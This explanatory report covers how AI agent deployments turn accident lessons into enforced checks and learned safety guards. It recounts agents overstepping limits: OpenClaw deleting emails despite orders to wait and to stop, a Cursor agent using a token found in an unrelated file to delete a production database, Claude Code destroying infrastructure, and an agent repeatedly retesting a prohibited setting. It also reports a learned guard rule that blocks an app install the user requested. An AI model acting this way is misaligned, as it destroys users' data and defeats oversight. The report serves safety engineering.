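For the minor accident, showing the lesson constantly is worse than having no lesson at all, because it distracts the agent in 98% of tasks and helps in only 2%. For the severe accident, constant display is better than a trigger, because the trigger misses one risky case in five and those misses do more harm than all the distraction. The two methods are equally good when preventing an accident is worth about 70 units.

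A lesson from a severe accident may therefore belong in the agent's context permanently, even if it makes the agent slightly worse at ordinary work. Only a few lessons can be kept this way, because each one distracts the agent on every task. If a company treats every accident as severe, its agent will have a long playbook like the one that hurt performance in the WebShop tests.

A wider trigger can work even better for severe accidents. Software can recognize most delete commands without understanding the situation, so a company could show the lesson about links before each one. If this trigger caught 98% of risky cases with 30% false alarms, its benefit would be 1.87 units for the severe accident, more than constant display, and 0.108 for the minor accident, less than the narrower trigger. A trigger for severe harms should therefore go off more often than one for minor harms.

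The assumption that the agent always heeds the lesson favors constant display. An agent may overlook a line it read hours earlier among hundreds of others, while a warning just before the command is harder to miss. If the agent overlooked the constantly displayed lesson in more than about 6% of risky tasks but always followed the triggered one, the original trigger would be better even for the severe accident.

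### Instructions that compaction removes

Constant display also requires the text to stay in the context. A rule in a file can survive compaction if the harness reloads it, but an instruction that the user gave only in conversation is lost unless the summary includes it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions that had undergone compaction. They used language models to find 269 requirements that users had stated before compaction and to check whether each appeared in the next summary. The summaries left out 19% of the requirements overall. They left out 6.2% of those about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. "Check with me before you delete anything" is an instruction about how to work, so it is one of the kinds more likely to be left out.

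The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent doesn't need the rule that it should ask first in order to continue deleting files. It can also reread its own code to find out what it was building, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

The losses grow as summaries replace earlier summaries. One programming test included three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Task scores are a poor guide to these losses. Changing how often the context was compacted had no measurable effect on the scores of the two models with the largest contexts.

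### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a person's accounts, while it was sorting her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began removing emails without approval and continued after two differently worded orders to stop. Yue wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini running the agent to shut it down (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

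Accounts of the damage differ. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent wiped the inbox, while the agent itself wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue said that compaction had removed her instruction. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to fill the context. She called it a "rookie mistake" to trust the agent because of the smaller test.

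The agent gave a different account. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue's question had just repeated the instruction, so only a log of the agent's context, not this reply, could show whether the instruction was there when the agent removed the emails.

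An experiment based on this case suggests that Yue's explanation is plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent an inbox and told it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until instructed. They ran 100 sessions with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary.

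The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the user's first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem but not all of it, since an agent can also break a rule that is still in its context.

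Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the software attaches to every new summary. In their broader tests, ordinary summaries kept only about 17% of such instructions, while the list contained more than 90%. With the list, models chose the action that followed the instruction in 93% to 96% of cases, up from about 54%. The models were only choosing between two options, so these rates may not hold for agents doing real tasks.

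The 17% is much lower than the share that survived in the real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and inserted a single instruction at the start of a very long history, often made by joining separate conversations. Both studies still support keeping a user's standing instructions outside the summary.

After the accident, OpenClaw wrote a rule into its memory file to show what it plans to do, get explicit approval, and then carry out the plan. It told Yue, "It won't happen again." The memory file survives compaction, so the new rule is better placed than the original instruction and addresses the cause Yue identified.

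But the apology and the memory entry show only that the model can state the right rule, not that its behavior has changed. It had already appeared to follow that rule for weeks on the test inbox. To test for a change, someone would have to count how often the agent removes emails without approval in later sessions with an inbox large enough to cause compaction.

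## Turning a lesson into a check the agent cannot skip

After OpenClaw removed Summer Yue's emails, it wrote itself a rule to get approval first. An agent can have such a rule in its context at the right moment and still break it. For accidents that would do serious damage, a company can enforce the lesson through permissions, approvals or system design instead of relying on a written rule.

### The PocketOS deletion

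PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an agent that hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. The agent decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an API token, a key that authorizes requests to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also authorized deleting volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request,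 and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production data on the volume along with its backups.

One of the agent's written safety rules prohibited guessing, and another prohibited destructive git commands, which change a project's version history, unless the user asked for them. The git rule did not literally cover cloud volumes, so the agent would have had to apply the principle behind it. The rule against guessing applied, but it was too general to require the agent to look up which environment the volume belonged to.

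When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, then listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a written confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. Like the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked, the confession is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent wrote it afterwards and on request.

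Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data a few days later, apparently in full. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Abdelwahab, explained that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. The agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

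The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but Railway's process for creating tokens did not make this option obvious. These limits control where a token works, so a token limited to the production environment could apparently still have deleted production data, even if its owner needed it only for domains.

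Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the accident Railway added the same delay to its API. An agent can still make the same mistake, but someone now has two days to notice and undo it.

Railway had an earlier chance to make this change. On April 13, another customer reported deleting the wrong production volume with the same request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The post does not mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard and quoted the documentation, which warned that the deletion was permanent. So Railway had a record of the accident and understood how it had happened, but the hazard was still there 11 days later.

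### A prohibited setting tested six times

A study at Amazon gives a clearer case of an agent breaking an explicit rule. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve the models behind book recommendations. In each experiment, an agent changed the code or settings, trained the model and compared its score with earlier results. In later runs, the agent received a file of instructions and past findings.

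The file recorded that training for 100 epochs, or 100 passes through the training data, caused overfitting, which means that the model fit its training data too closely and did worse on new data. The file also included an instruction not to test this setting again. The agent tested it at least six more times, reasoning each time that the circumstances had changed.

That reasoning could occasionally be right, because a setting that fails with one model may suit another. The note did not specify when the finding applied, so the agent had to judge this for itself. Chandran and colleagues think the file made repeats less frequent, but they had no comparison without it. They also did not count how often the agent left the setting alone because of the note, so the six repeats do not give a recurrence rate.

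Written prohibitions also failed in a system at Amazon where one experiment took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. The agent put the same prohibited file operation back into its code six times across four attempts. At that stage, a reviewing model described the problems and the agent had to fix them. The researchers replaced the reviewer with a Code Fixer, a model that rewrites every script before it runs.

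In its first use, the Code Fixer corrected 14 bugs, including one that would have run a job meant for eight processors on a single processor for more than ten hours. It later caught the same kind of error again. The acting agent could not skip this check or argue that the bug was acceptable this time.

This is not a controlled comparison between a note and a check, because the Code Fixer looked for programming errors, while the note about epochs concerned an experiment that ran correctly but gave poor results. The Code Fixer is also a model, so it can miss errors. For the prohibited setting, a few lines of ordinary code that reject any run with 100 epochs would be more reliable, as long as a person could lift the limit when circumstances had changed.

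### Advisory and enforced rules

An advisory rule works only if the model follows it, while an enforced rule applies whether or not the model does. Rules files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md are advisory. So are Cursor's built-in instructions, of which Crane wrote, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Account permissions, limits on a token and Railway's 48-hour delay are enforced.

Enforced rules can still fail because of bugs. Crane cites Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading files until the user approves its plan. He writes that in December 2025 a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in how the software enforced this restriction. An agent had deleted files and shut down programs that were running after the user told it not to run anything.

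A company can test a rule by putting a worthless file in a protected folder and having the agent try to delete it. The test is informative only if the agent sends the command and the system blocks it. If the agent declines to try, the test shows only that it followed the rule that time.

An enforced rule also has to cover every way the agent could take the prohibited action. The PocketOS agent searched other files until it found a token that worked. Restricting the agent's normal account protects little if the company leaves an administrator's token in a project folder.

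### Five remedies for the lost uploads

The table ranks five remedies for the invented accident by how much they depend on the agent's choice, from most to least.

| Remedy | Version for the lost uploads | What it depends on | Cost in delay and lost usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | A line in the rules file about finding a folder's real location before emptying it | The agent notices the line and obeys it | Almost no delay, but some distraction in other tasks |
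| Checklist | Before each deletion, the agent writes down the real location, the owner and the time of the latest backup | The agent does the checks and reports them accurately | Perhaps a minute per deletion |
| Required approval | The harness holds a deletion outside the build directory until a person approves it | The person understands what the agent is about to delete | The agent waits, possibly overnight |
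| Narrower permission | The agent's account cannot delete anything in the uploads folder | The permissions are correct and the agent has no other credentials | The agent cannot remove uploads even when a customer asks |
| Removal of the hazard | An engineer moves the uploads to storage that the build server cannot reach and removes the link | Nobody creates a similar link later | Several hours of work, and possibly a higher storage bill |

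A checklist becomes more reliable if software enforces part of it. The harness could refuse to delete a folder until the agent has run `realpath` on it. Better still, the harness could run `realpath` itself and compare the result with a list of permitted locations.

The command that destroyed the uploads was `rm -rf build/cache/*`, which appears to delete files inside the build directory. A check of the command's text alone would therefore have allowed it. Blocking the `rm` command would have stopped it but would miss a Python script that deletes the same files. A permission on the uploads folder would stop both, since the operating system applies it to the files' real location.

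Approvals are the easiest remedy to overuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent deletes files 200 times a week, and that four of these deletions affect anything outside the build directory. If a person takes ten minutes on average to respond, requiring approval for every deletion would leave the agent waiting about 33 hours a week. Requiring it only for those four would reduce the wait to 40 minutes, and the person would be more likely to read each request carefully.

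An undo period lets a deletion go ahead at once but delays its benefit. If the server had kept deleted files for 48 hours, as Railway now does with volumes, the customers' uploads would have survived. But the user wanted to free disk space, and the files would have kept taking it up for those two days. The company could exempt folders it has confirmed to be build caches from the undo period, because software can regenerate their contents.

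Chandran and colleagues suggest a similar distinction based on how serious an error would be. In the system where errors were less serious, experiments took less than an hour and software reversed bad changes afterwards, as it did in 4 of 21 experiments in one run. In the system where errors were more serious, they checked the code in advance. They describe this principle as an observation from two systems, not a proven rule. For an agent that deletes files, whether anyone can restore them probably matters more than how long the task takes.

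In the earlier example, which used invented values, the record prevented 40% of repeats. A hard check works even if the lesson never reaches the agent or the agent ignores it, so a check that covered every similar situation would prevent 56%. The remaining 44% would come from errors that no permission can prevent until someone has noticed and understood them.

### Why hospitals often choose weak remedies

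Patient-safety specialists rank remedies in a similar way. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), a guide to hospital investigations, comes with an action hierarchy for judging how strong a proposed remedy is. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Action hierarchy tool*, a version for Massachusetts hospitals, explains that remedies aimed directly at human error, such as training, are generally weaker than changes to the system, but that system changes are often harder to engineer.

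The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool* lists double checks among the weaker actions, along with warnings, new policies and training. The ranking for agents puts required approval in the middle because the agent cannot skip it. But for the person giving it, approval is much like a double check, and someone who is tired or rushed may approve the wrong deletion.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) counts the remedies that one large American teaching hospital proposed. It reviews 302 investigations from 2001 to 2008, 106 of which led to proposals. The abstract gives a total of 731 remedies, but the detailed results and percentages are based on 499.

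| Type of remedy | Share of 499 proposals |
|---|---|
| Training | 20.0% |
| Process change | 19.6% |
| Policy reinforcement | 15.2% |
| Policy change | 8.8% |
| Counseling | 6.8% |
| Change to the physical environment | 4.8% |
| Change to information technology | 4.6% |
| Institutional change | 1.8% |
| Other types | 18.2% |

Training, counseling and the two kinds of policy remedy made up 51% of the proposals, while changes to the physical environment, information technology or the institution made up 11%.

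In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective and that human error had played a part, so they proposed reminding staff of the policy at meetings. The hospital had 25 cases of objects left inside patients over eight years, and they kept happening even though it investigated each one.

Kellogg and colleagues think that weak remedies explain why such accidents recur. Their data fit this explanation but cannot establish it, because the study covered a single hospital, had no comparison group with stronger remedies, and recorded what investigators proposed rather than what the hospital did. Some of these accidents might have happened even with the best remedies available.

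Weak remedies are still useful while a company prepares stronger ones. The Minnesota Department of Health tells investigators to find at least one strong or intermediate action for each cause, and accepts weaker actions as temporary measures. After the lost uploads, a company could add a reminder to the rules file within minutes and narrow the agent's permissions the next day. But the reminder may make the problem look solved, so nobody changes the permissions.

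A company can't build a hard check for every lesson. RCA2 recommends ranking hazards by how severe and how likely the harm is, instead of investigating only events that injured someone. For a near-miss, investigators rate the severity of the harm that could plausibly have resulted. By this standard, the attempt to delete the shared folder would have deserved attention a week before the uploads disappeared, and a review of the agent's permissions then might have protected both folders.

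### What Alexey Grigorev changed

In February 2026 Claude Code destroyed the infrastructure behind a course platform run by Alexey Grigorev. Fortune (2026) attributed the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev's own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes a longer series of errors.

Grigorev used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and lists what exists in a state file. He had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive containing the old state file to his new laptop. The agent unpacked the archive, replaced the current state file with the old one and announced that it would run `terraform destroy`. Because the old file listed the live platform, the command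 deleted the platform's network, servers and database.

The database held two and a half years of students' work. Its automatic snapshots disappeared too, but Amazon's support staff found one that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev's experience shows the limits of human approval. He saw the agent's announcement and let it continue because it seemed logical to use Terraform to remove duplicates that Terraform had created. He did not know that the agent had replaced the state file. Earlier, the agent had advised him to keep his new website separate from the existing infrastructure, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

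Grigorev described these remedies shortly after the accident:

- The agent no longer runs Terraform commands or writes files for this work. Grigorev reviews each plan and runs the commands himself.
- The state file is in shared cloud storage instead of on one laptop.
- Both Terraform and Amazon's cloud service have deletion protection switched on.
- Backups exist outside Terraform's control, and the backup storage keeps earlier versions of deleted files.
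- Every night, software restores a copy of the database and runs a simple query to confirm that it works.

These measures all change the system rather than remind the agent to be careful. Moving the state file removes the condition that started the accident. The separate backups would make a deletion less harmful but would not prevent it, and the nightly test can catch a useless backup before it is needed. Deletion protection is weaker than it looks. Grigorev acknowledges that someone can switch it off from the command line, and an agent with sufficient permissions could do the same.

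The main drawback is that Grigorev has to read every plan and run every command, which takes away much of the benefit of using an agent for this work. He also pays to store an extra copy of the database. His cloud bill rose by about 10%, but that was for faster support during the recovery, not for prevention.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev discussed why limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. In his own earlier description of the incident, he was still only considering separate cloud accounts for development and production, which would protect the live platform even if he misread a plan.

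### Procedures in Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, Claudius, could search the web, set prices, talk to customers and keep notes. In the first phase, in 2025, it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money.

One employee complained about a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, pointing out that they made up 99% of the customers. Anthropic reports that Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic does not report whether the decision was in Claudius's notes at the time, so the agent could have lost the lesson or disregarded it. Customers also kept asking for discounts, and Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to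 agree.

In phase one, Claudius often responded to requests for new products by immediately quoting a low price and an optimistic delivery date. For the second phase, Anthropic told it to follow procedures, which required it to research the price and delivery time before answering. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), this was among the most effective changes. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compared such procedures to "a kind of institutional memory" that helps employees avoid common mistakes.

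Anthropic describes this as forcing the agent to follow procedures, but it did so by prompting the agent to check, which makes the procedure a checklist rather than a hard check in the ranking above. The shop also had a hard check, since Claudius had no access to a payment system and a person had to make every purchase.

Anthropic also added a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash, whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which gave customers back some of the money they had lost in discounts. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic noted that it shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. Approval from a similar agent may therefore protect much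 less than approval from an informed person.

The shop's results improved in phase two, but the experiment doesn't show how much the procedures helped, because Anthropic changed many other things at once. It moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, revised the instructions, and added tools for tracking customers and comparing suppliers. The inventory system began to show what Claudius had paid for each item, which made it easier to avoid selling at a loss. Employees also grew tired of asking for deals. To measure the procedures' effect, Anthropic would have had to compare runs with and without them, keeping the model, tools and customers the same.

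## Guards that learn from past unsafe actions

In Project Vend, the manager agent Seymour Cash acted as a guard because the agent Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. Unlike a reminder, a guard still works if the agent forgets or ignores the rule, as long as the harness enforces the guard's verdicts. A guard can also take the circumstances into account. A fixed permission on the uploads folder would block even a deletion that a customer had asked for, while a guard could read the request and allow it.

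A guard can also learn from past cases, including its own mistakes. But most guards are language models, so they sometimes approve dangerous actions or block safe ones. A badly learned rule can make either error more common.

### AGrail's checklists

*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an early guard that learns. The guard stores a checklist for each type of action, such as moving a file. When the agent proposes an action, one copy of a language model retrieves the checklists for similar actions, merges duplicate checks and adds new ones. A second copy carries out the checks, using software tools if necessary. It deletes any check that is redundant or wrong, or that would block a legitimate action, and the system saves the revised list.

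In one example, a user asks an agent to move a file to a location where it would overwrite an existing file. The command looks harmless, so the guard runs a tool to check whether a file already exists at the destination. A guard would have needed a similar check to catch the command that destroyed the uploads.

Luo and colleagues tested AGrail on operating-system tasks, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AGrail blocked 4.4% of harmless actions, while the same model with only a prompt blocked half. When the danger depended on the surroundings, as with the overwritten file, AGrail missed 5% of harmful actions and the prompted model missed 20%. Two other guards blocked no harmless actions but missed at least 85% of these harmful actions.

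Memory helped most when the underlying model was weak. On a test of safety rules for website tasks, Claude's score rose from 95.6 without memory to 99.1 with a memory that AGrail updated as it went, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 67.9 to 84.1. GPT-4o-mini's results also varied widely with the order of the cases, so two companies that had the same accidents in a different order could end up with different guards.

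### How LiSA learns from reported errors

AGrail relies on a model to decide which checks are wrong. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, use corrections from people instead. LiSA starts with a guard that answers "allow" or "refuse". The guard's model never changes, but LiSA updates the memory it consults:

1. Users report some of the guard's mistakes, along with the answer they consider correct. In the experiments, these reports arrive at the end of each simulated day.
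2. A stronger model turns the day's reports into at most three general rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing something. One such rule lets people in confidential roles share public information, such as event schedules. The software merges similar rules from different days and adds up the cases for and against them.
3. The software looks for groups of similar cases with different correct answers. For each group, it writes a pair of local rules that point out what differs. In one group, someone tells others that a man named Ben attended a lecture. This was acceptable for an ordinary public lecture but not for an event held by a fringe group with radical beliefs.
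4. When a new case arrives, the software retrieves the most similar rules. It shows the guard a general rule only if there is enough evidence for it. Local rules don't have to pass this test, because their purpose is to draw attention to exceptions.

If no rule qualifies, the guard decides as it would have without a memory.

### How much three cases prove

Suppose a guard's records contain three deletions of a certain kind, and all three were unsafe. The observed rate is 100%, but three cases are weak evidence that the next one will be unsafe too. LiSA estimates how often a rule is right from the number of cases that support it, s, and the number that contradict it, c. It starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any evidence arrives. The cases then give this probability distribution for the true rate θ:

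θ ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

LiSA's confidence in the rule is the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability, called the 5% lower bound. If no case contradicts the rule, the bound is 0.05^(1/(s + 1)).

| Cases for | Cases against | 5% lower bound | Above LiSA's threshold of 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 0.47 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0.57 | Yes |
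| 30 | 0 | 0.91 | Yes |

Accuracy alone would make a rule with one supporting case look as reliable as a rule with thirty. With the lower bound, a rule needs five supporting cases if no case contradicts it, and seven if one does.

The bound is only as reliable as LiSA's counts, which can include reports unrelated to the rule. When LiSA creates a rule from a day's reports, it counts every report with the same correct answer in the rule's favor. A report about an email could therefore support a rule about deleting folders, if the correct answer to both was "refuse". A company would get a more meaningful number by counting only the cases to which the rule applies.

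### LiSA's results

Kim and colleagues simulated deployments with three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ contain questions about whether it is appropriate to share certain information, and AgentHarm contains harmful requests to agents. In the privacy tests, the guard judged 50 cases a day for ten days, and the researchers measured its progress on 500 other cases. In the AgentHarm test, it judged 60 cases a day for five days, and they measured its progress on 116 others.

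They compared LiSA with AGrail, with Synapse, which retrieves similar past cases, and with a version of ReasoningBank that learned general rules from the same reports. The table shows average macro-F1 scores with a small Gemini model as the guard. Macro-F1 penalizes both missed dangers and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Method | What it remembers | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
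|---|---|---|---|
| Guard without memory | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | Checklists | 0.857 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Corrected cases | 0.891 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | General rules | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | General and local rules | 0.962 | 0.917 |

General rules worked better than individual cases when the reports were correct, but they lost this advantage when reports were wrong, because a single false report can become a rule that affects many later decisions.

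LiSA's two additions, local rules and a confidence test, helped in different conditions. With correct reports, removing the local rules lowered its score to 0.931, while removing the confidence test lowered it only to 0.959. With 20% of reports wrong, LiSA scored 0.854 without the confidence test. Testing each rule by its accuracy raised the score to 0.883, and using a lower bound on that accuracy instead raised it to 0.917.

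The wrong reports in this experiment were random, but users' mistakes often follow a pattern. An employee who dislikes interruptions might report every block as a false alarm, and each report would make the mistaken rule seem better supported. Users also notice a block immediately but may not discover a missed danger for weeks, so early reports could make the guard too permissive. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, correlated or systematically wrong. They also tested the guard's answers to written cases, which is easier than stopping an agent mid-task.

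The threshold poorly suits rare, severe accidents. If the lost uploads were the only case behind a rule, the rule's confidence would be 0.22, and LiSA would not show it to the guard until several more cases had accumulated. LiSA can use separate thresholds for rules that refuse actions and rules that allow them. A company could set a low threshold for refusing irreversible actions, but Kim and colleagues did not establish how well this would balance missed dangers against false alarms.

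### SHE and its pairs of cases

A company can also let an agent fail in a test environment and improve its safeguards there. Qu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SHE*, do this by editing four parts of the harness:

- The system prompt gives the agent general safety instructions.
- The rule bank describes dangerous situations, what the software should do about them, and harmless exceptions.
- The tool policy controls which tools the agent may use and when, and checks their output.
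- The safety memory pairs prohibited behavior with similar behavior that is allowed, and includes cases of both.

SHE adds a failure to the safety memory only if it remains unsolved after two rounds of edits or comes back after a fix. *Membrane* (2026) uses a similar format, in which each entry lists the conditions that make a request unsafe, the evidence required and the exceptions that make it safe.

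In each round, the agent attempts 15 tasks, both normally and under five kinds of attack, such as planted instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 diagnoses the failures, traces them to a part of the harness and proposes a small edit. SHE keeps the new version only if it is safer and at least as good at completing tasks. It accepted only five versions over 20 rounds.

In one task, the user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app to their phone. The agent searched for apps, opened the app store and tried to install one, but a general rule blocked the installation. SHE learned a narrower rule that lets the agent recommend apps and explain how to get them, but not install them for the user. It also learned to detect false claims that an app had been installed. By the benchmark's standard this is an improvement, but the rule still blocks the download the user asked for. If a company considers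 such installations safe, the rule will cause a false alarm every time the agent attempts one.

Qu and colleagues tested the result on 185 other tasks from the same benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench.

| Measure | No safeguards | SHE before learning | SHE after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behavior without an attack | 42.9% | 25.7% | 19.8% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 34.6% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Users' tasks completed under attack | 38.7% | 33.5% | 47.6% |

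Before learning, the safeguards made the agent safer but reduced the number of tasks it completed. After learning, they made it safer still, and it completed more tasks than an agent with no safeguards. These completion rates cover only runs under attack, so they don't show how often SHE interfered with ordinary work.

The safety memory seems to have mattered most among the learned parts. When Qu and colleagues restored its original version and kept the other learned parts, task completion under attack fell from 47.6% to 40.7%, and unsafe behavior without an attack rose from 19.8% to 26.4%. Restoring the original rule bank instead lowered completion under attack only to 47.2% and left unsafe behavior without an attack unchanged. This fits the idea that a guard needs examples of what to allow as well as what to block, but the experiment did not test a memory of only prohibited cases.

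GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and judged the test runs, so the edits might have scored better than they would have with another judge, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gain. When DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed the edits and the evaluation stayed the same, the rate of unsafe behavior without an attack fell to 17.6% and the attack success rate fell to 4.3%. Task completion under attack was 40.4%, lower than with GPT-5.5's edits but higher than before learning.

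### Was the blocked action dangerous?

SHE can repeat its 15 tasks to test whether an edit helped, but an agent at work usually gets each task only once. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave an agent 1,024 tasks in a fixed order and let the system learn only from those already finished. After each task, a model could update the written safety guidance, which included memories, procedures and advice on interpreting the guard. After 512 tasks, the researchers also retrained the guard, a small separate model, on its past decisions. The training penalized both false alarms and missed dangers, with a heavier penalty for missed dangers.

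When a guard blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have done, so it can be hard to learn whether the guard was right. If a guard had stopped the agent from emptying `build/cache`, the disk would have stayed full and the user might have complained. The log would look much the same whether the folder was a real cache or a link to the uploads. If every block is recorded as a danger avoided, the guard will become stricter after each false alarm, but it will lose good rules if every complaint is treated as proof of a mistake.

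Cheng and colleagues gave the model that updates the guidance detailed instructions for assigning blame. It must treat the official feedback on a finished task as the truth and the guard's verdict as evidence that may be wrong. It must not take a block alone as proof of danger or of a false alarm, or change the advice on interpreting the guard because of a single false alarm. If feedback shows that a blocked action was safe and authorized, the model may record the conditions that made it safe but not a way around the guard, because that could also help the agent get around a correct block.

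The official feedback comes from the benchmarks' evaluators. *Membrane* also relies on its test setup, which labels each decision as correct, an excessive refusal or a missed danger. Companies don't have such a source for their agents' everyday work. They can settle some cases by inspection. For example, finding the real location of `build/cache` would show whether deleting its contents was dangerous. For other actions, such as a blocked email to a customer, a person has to decide. That person should not be the user who complained, because that user has an interest in the answer.

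Of the 1,024 tasks, 28.4% had unsafe outcomes when neither the guidance nor the guard changed. This fell to 18.0% with updated guidance and to 14.0% when the researchers also retrained the guard. Task completion rose from 43.8% to 75.2% and then to 76.1%, so most of the improvement came from the written guidance. A version of SHE that learned from the same tasks had unsafe outcomes in 24.1% of them and completed 63.9%.

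The gains came mainly from tasks in which someone was attacking the agent. On 200 unseen tasks of this kind, unsafe outcomes fell from 20% to zero, and completion rose from 2% to 88%. On 100 unseen tasks about agent safety more generally, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23% and completion fell from 73% to 68%, though differences this small could be chance. After the guard was retrained on all 1,024 tasks, unsafe outcomes returned to 17% and completion rose to 72%. Nobody attacked the agent that deleted the uploads, so the general safety tasks are the better guide to such accidents, and learning brought no clear benefit on them.

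Retraining also made the guard slightly more prone to false alarms. On ATBench, a separate set of agent runs, the share of unsafe cases it caught rose from 72.8% to 75.5%, while the share of safe cases it flagged rose from 10.4% to 11.7%. Most of an agent's actions are safe, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate can add more false alarms than catches. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 deletions are dangerous and that the guard performs as it did on ATBench. The retrained guard would catch seven or eight of the ten, but it would also block about 116 safe deletions. Compared with the original guard, it would cause about 13 more false alarms and catch an average of 0.3 more dangerous deletions.

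### Over-blocking after one bad accident

A company that has lost customers' uploads may want its guard to block similar actions. A model asked to write the rule might write "Block any attempt to empty a cache folder". That rule would have prevented the accident, and it fits the only case on record.

But if the agent had already emptied ten real caches without problems, the rule would have been right in only one case out of eleven. Counting those ten cases would lower its lower bound from 0.22 to 0.03, but LiSA would not count them because it learns only from reported errors. It would first get evidence against the rule when the guard blocked a routine cleanup and the user complained. A guard that learns from accidents therefore also needs records of uneventful actions.

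If one cache folder in a thousand is really a link to important files, the rule will block 999 safe cleanups for every dangerous one. Disks then fill up and builds fail, and employees may delete the files by hand without checking them, or switch the guard off. The company could end up less safe than before it added the rule. A broad block may still make sense for a day or two while engineers look for other misleading links.

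A pair of cases in the style of SHE's safety memory would support a better rule:

| Block | Allow |
|---|---|
| Emptying a folder whose real location is outside the project's build directory | Emptying a real build cache, or removing a link without touching the files behind it |

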